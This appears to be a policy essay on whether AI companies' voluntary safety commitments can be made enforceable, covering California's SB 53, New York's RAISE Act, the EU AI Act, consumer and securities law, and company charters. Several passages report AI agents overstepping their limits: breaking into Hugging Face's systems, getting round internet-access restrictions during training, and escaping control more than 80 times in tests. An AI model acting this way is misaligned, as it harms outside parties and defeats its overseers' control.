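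By the end of July 2025, Google and OpenAI had both signed agreements with the Pentagon. A competitor's lower safety standards explain these changes less well than they explain Anthropic's. The government had become a valuable customer, and the old pledges were an obstacle to selling to it. Google's pledge had lasted almost seven years, but the staff protests that produced it had ended long before 2025. OpenAI later added a clause limiting surveillance to its Pentagon contract after a user boycott, which suggests that public pressure can still win a limit while the pressure lasts.

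### How well companies keep their promises

In 2023, fifteen leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Among other things, they promised to test models before release, protect model weights and label AI-generated content.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) used a detailed scheme to score all sixteen companies on the eight commitments, counting only what each company had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

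A zero means that outsiders could not tell whether the company had kept its promise to protect its weights. The company may still have protected them, since it has good reasons not to describe its defences. The 2023 commitments did not require companies to publish evidence on each point, so a company could sign and do little without being questioned about it.

The promises companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 were easier to check in one respect, because sixteen developers, later joined by others, agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. By Williams and Freund's count, twelve companies had published frameworks by March 2026, so at least four signatories had not.

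Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Low marks were likely, because those industries have decades of practice. The study graded what the frameworks contained, not whether companies obeyed them, but a framework with vague thresholds is easy to obey. A signatory can also loosen its Seoul promise without withdrawing from it, as Anthropic's version 3.0 shows, because each company sets its own thresholds and decides what to do when a model reaches them.

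Anthropic's record on its newer promises is better so far. It published its first risk report in February and a second, *Risk Report* (2026), in August. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one of its non-binding goals almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal system that could find ways round its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. Anthropic made the comparison itself, so this is not independent proof. But the goal was specific and had a date, and the company had said beforehand that it was only moderately confident of meeting it.

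### Outside evaluators and the White House Accord

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies with much the same access as employees. He committed Anthropic to doing this regardless of what other developers did, and OpenAI promised to match the commitment. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump.

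The Associated Press reported that the accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the external audit provision as a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which may be meant to provide that oversight.

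On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this access to METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They may publish their findings without Anthropic's approval. The company can ask them to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs permission to publish.

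Anthropic's policy already allowed outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to publish any criticism that did not reveal confidential information. Those reviewers receive a report written by Anthropic and can ask questions about it, whereas METR's staff can look at the company's internal systems themselves. The arrangement also makes it harder for Anthropic to back out quietly, because METR would notice if its access shrank and could say so. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but Anthropic, unlike a bank, agreed to this scrutiny voluntarily and could end it.

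The team's small size is another limit. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. His firm sells security services, but his point about workload is plausible. Six people can still investigate a few important questions in depth if they choose the questions themselves.

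In November Amodei asked Congress to go further, outlining a law that included risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. His proposal partly answers Williams and Freund's complaint in the spring that Anthropic's own argument about competition should lead it to push harder for regulation.

### Pauses that no competitor had to match

In the summer of 2026, developers stopped some of their most valuable work without waiting for competitors to do the same. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), it then suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations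 in badly configured tests, stopped its external hacking evaluations and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models in September, after an agent in training got round the restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that the company had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

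These decisions count against the claim that competition prevents a frontier developer from stopping alone. OpenAI gave up weeks of training and a planned product while its rivals continued. But it did so after its agents had attacked another company and drawn Congress's attention, when continuing might have harmed it more than stopping. The pauses were also short or covered only part of the work, and OpenAI alone decided when it had done enough to resume.

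The promise Anthropic dropped in February was meant for a harder case, in which a company sees a danger coming, nobody has yet been hurt and a competitor is about to take the lead. Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he and his colleagues would make that judgment themselves.

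## Laws, regulators and company charters that can make a voluntary commitment enforceable

A legislature can punish companies for breaking their own safety policies without deciding what those policies should contain. California did so in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law treats AI developers much as the Accardi principle treats US agencies. Both may write and change their own rules, but they must follow them while the rules are in force.

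### What SB 53 requires

Most of the law applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), such a company must do the following:

1. Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessment and the security of unreleased models' weights.
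2. Follow the framework.
3. Review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days, together with a justification.
4. Publish a report with each new model that summarises the risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part.
5. Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and regularly send it a confidential summary of the risks from models the company uses internally.
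6. Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million. Late amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, so customers and rival companies cannot enforce a framework under this law. Employees who work on these risks can report a breach to the attorney general, and can sue if the company retaliates.

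The law lets the company decide how strong its promises are. For example, the company's framework must describe how it "approaches" outside assessment, but that approach may involve very little outside assessment.

### A developer drops a test in June

Suppose a developer called Cedar has published a framework promising that an outside laboratory will spend six weeks testing every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. In June, Cedar has a model ready and wants to release it on 1 July without the test.

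| What Cedar does | Result under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Releases the model and leaves the promise in place | Breaks the law |
| Releases the model on 1 July and deletes the promise on 2 July | Breaks the law, because the promise applied on the day of release |
| Deletes the promise on 20 June, publishes the change and a justification that day, and releases on 1 July | Complies |
| Deletes the promise on 20 June, releases on 1 July and publishes the change on 19 July | Unclear |
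| Keeps the promise but argues that it never covered this kind of model | Depends on the wording |

The fourth case is unclear because the law gives Cedar 30 days to publish a change but does not settle whether Cedar can rely on the change before publishing it. The attorney general could argue that a company must comply with its published framework. Even if Cedar won that argument, its report on the model would be due by 1 July and would have to state how far outside evaluators took part, so an attentive reader could notice that the laboratory was missing.

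Cedar must justify the change, but the law sets no standard for a good reason. It would probably be enough for Cedar to say, truthfully, that its competitors do not run this test. Cedar also needs nobody's approval, whereas a US agency that repeals a regulation may have to defend its reasons to a judge. The law therefore does little to stop Cedar from dropping the test, though it makes it hard to do so secretly.

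The penalty is small compared with the profits at stake. If releasing early earns Cedar $50 million a week, skipping the test is worth $300 million, or 300 times the maximum penalty for one violation. The law does not specify how to count violations, so the attorney general might claim several. Bad publicity and the cost of an investigation would probably worry Cedar more than the penalty.

### The first disputes

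The first public accusation came in February 2026, when OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes the model as the first that the company treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity, though it had no definitive proof that the model reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that treating the model as High risk meant OpenAI's framework required safeguards against it deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

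*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns on AI policy, read the same documents and found no ambiguity.

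OpenAI may always have intended the framework to be read this way. But it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure whether a model can work independently for long periods, so outsiders could hardly check its defence. It could have avoided the dispute by amending the framework before the release and publishing its reasons, which SB 53 makes easy. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, some experts again questioned whether the company had properly put these safeguards in place.

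California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also claims the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

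The choice of laws makes sense because they differ in remedies and scope. SB 53 lets the attorney general recover money, up to $1 million per violation. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the ones he considers dangerous. The older laws can also cover statements and policies outside the published framework. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

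SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Most of its categories of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the attack fits that description.

### Why Anthropic keeps two frameworks

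Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, arguing that the bill would make companies "publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks". In December 2025, it published its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. Anthropic said its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which then still contained the promise to pause, would "remain our voluntary safety policy" and would reflect what the company thought best practice should be, even where the law required something different.

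The separation is useful because the compliance framework can cover the subjects that regulators list, while the voluntary policy concentrates on what the company considers most important. By July 2026, for example, Anthropic was describing harmful manipulation as one of the risks its compliance framework covered. The European Union's code of practice also lists manipulation as a risk, which may be why the framework covers it.

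The separation probably also limits what California can enforce. If SB 53 requires a company to comply only with the document it names as its framework, Anthropic can break or rewrite its voluntary policy without a penalty. Anthropic wrote in December that the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly", then dropped its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect. It published the new policy with a long explanation, but SB 53 may not have required it to do so.

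The attorney general could argue that SB 53 also covers Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which fits the law's definition of a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Anthropic could answer that the law requires one framework and that it has published one. No court appears to have decided the point.

The law's ban on misleading statements covers a company's "management of catastrophic risk" in general. If Anthropic claimed to have run a test under its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and had not, the attorney general could act. The law therefore probably requires Anthropic to be honest about the policy, but does not require the company to follow it.

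### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same approach. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The bill the legislature first passed was much stricter and would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law.

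Illinois has passed a law that will require audits from 2028. An auditor could find a skipped test without waiting for an employee or a watchdog to complain. But an auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own framework would have to pass any developer that did, even if the framework required almost nothing.

The EU's AI Act deals with that problem by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", whatever they have promised. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. A company that signs it agrees to write a safety framework, send it to the European Commission's AI Office and follow it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that refuses or withdraws must still satisfy the Act in some other way.

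Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can also decide that a framework is too weak, which California's attorney general cannot do under SB 53.

However, the code gives the public less information. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a commentary on OpenAI's attempt to have California accept its European commitments in place of state rules, objects that the code is mostly about informing regulators and customers on request and treats public disclosure as optional. Outsiders discovered the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute by comparing two public documents, which they could not have done if only a regulator had seen them.

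### Whether Washington can override the states

Congress can override state laws on AI, but it has so far declined to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, and supporters failed to get a similar provision into that year's defence act. In a December executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal grants. The order could not cancel a state statute, because only Congress or a court can do that.

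In *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the California Department of Justice counts three federal attempts to prevent state regulation and promises to keep defending the state's laws. SB 53 was still in force when the department issued that statement in October 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom had defended the law partly because there was no comprehensive federal framework. Anthropic wants Congress to pass a similar national law that would make lying about compliance an explicit offence. A national law could strengthen the state rules or replace them with weaker ones, depending on its terms.

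SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a developer and a federal body, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. If the Pentagon and a supplier agreed to keep a model entirely secret, they could argue that their contract overrode the duty to publish a report on it. The public might not find out, because the contract could be secret too.

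### Laws against misleading customers and investors

The Federal Trade Commission can act against any company that deceives its customers, even if no law required the company to make the promise it broke. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses under the name Hooked on Phonics. The company had promised not to rent out customers' personal information without their consent, but it then changed its privacy policy and rented out information it had collected under the old one. The commission treated this as unlawful, and Gateway agreed to give up the few thousand dollars it had made from the rentals.

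That case suggests that a company cannot always escape a promise by amending it, at least when customers have already given something up because they relied on it. This principle is harder to apply to safety commitments. If a hospital buys an AI system because the developer promised to test every version, the developer could materially deceive the hospital by secretly deciding to stop testing. But a promise to pause research does not obviously influence what anyone buys.

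The Federal Trade Commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It typically obtains a twenty-year order instead, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the commission accused it of breaking a 2012 privacy order. A company that has been caught once therefore has much more to fear from a second broken promise. Customers cannot sue under the federal statute, but many state consumer laws let them sue.

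Securities law protects investors in a similar way. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after the first of the aircraft's two fatal crashes. Boeing did not admit or deny the findings. Investors who lost money because of a misleading statement can also sue, so a publicly traded company has many potential enforcers.

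But securities law requires a company only to describe its risks, not to reduce them. An AI developer can warn investors that it may change its safety policy at any time, and then do so. The law helps most with disclosing bad news that a company would prefer to keep private, such as Anthropic's warning to investors about automated research.

### Charters, trustees and attorneys general

The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, supervise charitable assets. OpenAI began as a charity, so its plan to reorganise as a more conventional company had to survive their scrutiny. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta announced that he had secured concessions on the use of those assets, on the priority of safety and on keeping the company in California.

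Under the terms the two attorneys general accepted in October 2025, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the foundation's board can stop the release of a model, even one within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The company must also notify the attorneys general before it significantly changes its governance.

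These undertakings are harder to drop than a safety framework because OpenAI made them to officials who can take it to court. But other people can do little if those officials lose interest. The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported that in 2026 a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to investigate possible conflicts of interest in a contract between OpenAI and the chip maker Cerebras, and to reaffirm that the company's structure gave enough oversight of its executives. The coalition could not compel him to do either. Both attorneys general are elected, so their successors may have other priorities. The safety committee has the power to stop a release, but no duty to use it in any particular case.

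Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can over time appoint a majority of the company's directors and so influence the board's decisions on the Responsible Scaling Policy. But if the board and the trustees agree to weaken a promise, the trust does not protect anyone who relied on that promise.

Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, because the design was experimental and might need correcting. The company, and groups of shareholders who had owned enough shares for long enough, could go to court to enforce the trust's terms, but members of the public could not.

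| Route | Who can enforce it | Who can change the promise or rule |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | The company can change its framework if it publishes the change and a reason; state legislators or Congress can change the law |
| RAISE Act | New York's attorney general | Much the same |
| EU AI Act and code | The European Commission | The company can revise its framework, but only EU legislators can remove the duty to reduce risk |
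| Consumer law | The Federal Trade Commission; state attorneys general and some customers under state law | The company, though not always for people who relied on the old promise |
| Securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission and investors who lost money | The company, if it does not mislead investors |
| OpenAI's undertakings | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | OpenAI, in practice with their agreement |
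| Anthropic's trust | The company and some large shareholders | A large enough majority of shareholders |

State attorneys general, who appear often in this table, can act without a law written for AI. Florida's has asked a court to stop OpenAI from continuing its frontier work without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If a judge agreed, a court order would require OpenAI to accept a kind of scrutiny that developers have so far allowed voluntarily.

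### What happened in the chemical industry

Chemical companies tried self-regulation long before AI developers did. In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which it made a condition of membership from 1989. Members promised to follow codes of practice on pollution, accidents and other subjects. In the programme's first decade, the association did not require outside audits or expel companies for failing to comply.

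In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the chemical industry's voluntary program reduced pollution. Using the pollution figures that American factories must report to the federal government, they followed about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more for their size were more likely to join the program. Pollution fell across the industry, but no faster among members than among other companies, and by some measures more slowly.

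Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from other firms in ways that also affected their pollution. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to correct for this with data from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion study, they found that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident by about 69 per cent.

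One plausible explanation for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas extra pollution mostly harms other people and is easy to overlook. If so, AI developers may be more likely to keep voluntary promises to protect their models from theft than promises that mainly benefit outsiders.

Voluntary programmes seem to work better when they expel members that break the rules. In a 2003 comparison of four trade-association programmes, Lenox and Jennifer Nash found that heavier polluters tended to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, while cleaner companies tended to join a forestry programme that expelled rule-breakers. The chemical association later began requiring members to get certified by outside auditors.

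Responsible Care is an imperfect guide to AI. Researchers could test whether it worked only because the government already required factories to report how much they polluted. No equivalent figure exists for the catastrophic risk a developer creates, so a programme for AI could fail in the same way without anyone being able to show it.

### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

A company that faces penalties for breaking its promises has a reason to make fewer of them. The Supreme Court raised the same concern about agencies in the 1979 case on the tax investigators' manual. A company's lawyers can also replace "will test" with "may test", or move an ambitious commitment into a document the law does not reach. Anthropic's two frameworks show how a company can arrange its promises in this way, whatever its motive.

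The evidence so far gives the objection only modest support. Anthropic made its largest retreat, dropping its promise to pause, in its voluntary policy, where it probably did not face a penalty under SB 53. Competition explains that change better than fear of the law does. The law's penalties, capped at $1 million per violation, may also be too small to have much effect on how companies write their frameworks.

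Defenders of enforcement also point out that an impressive promise may be worth little if nobody has to keep it, and Williams and Freund accepted Anthropic's weaker policy for a similar reason. Responsible Care's members made broad promises about pollution but did no better than companies that made none.

A law can also punish a company for lying about its goals but not for missing them, and require it to keep only the commitments that it labels as firm. Anthropic's non-binding roadmap would count as a set of goals. Readers would know which promises they could rely on, though companies might label very few as firm.

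The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* concludes instead that companies should not write the standards by which others judge them. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said SB 53 asks a developer to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. If a legislature sets minimum requirements, a developer cannot escape them by promising less. But legislators must then know which tests and safeguards work, and the law may keep requiring them after the technology has changed.

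California's legislators chose to learn from the companies' practice first, and SB 53 requires the state to review each year which developers and models the law should cover. If legislators later raise the penalty to deter violations more strongly, they would also need to require some minimum content in the frameworks, as the EU has done, because a higher penalty alone would give companies more reason to write vague ones.
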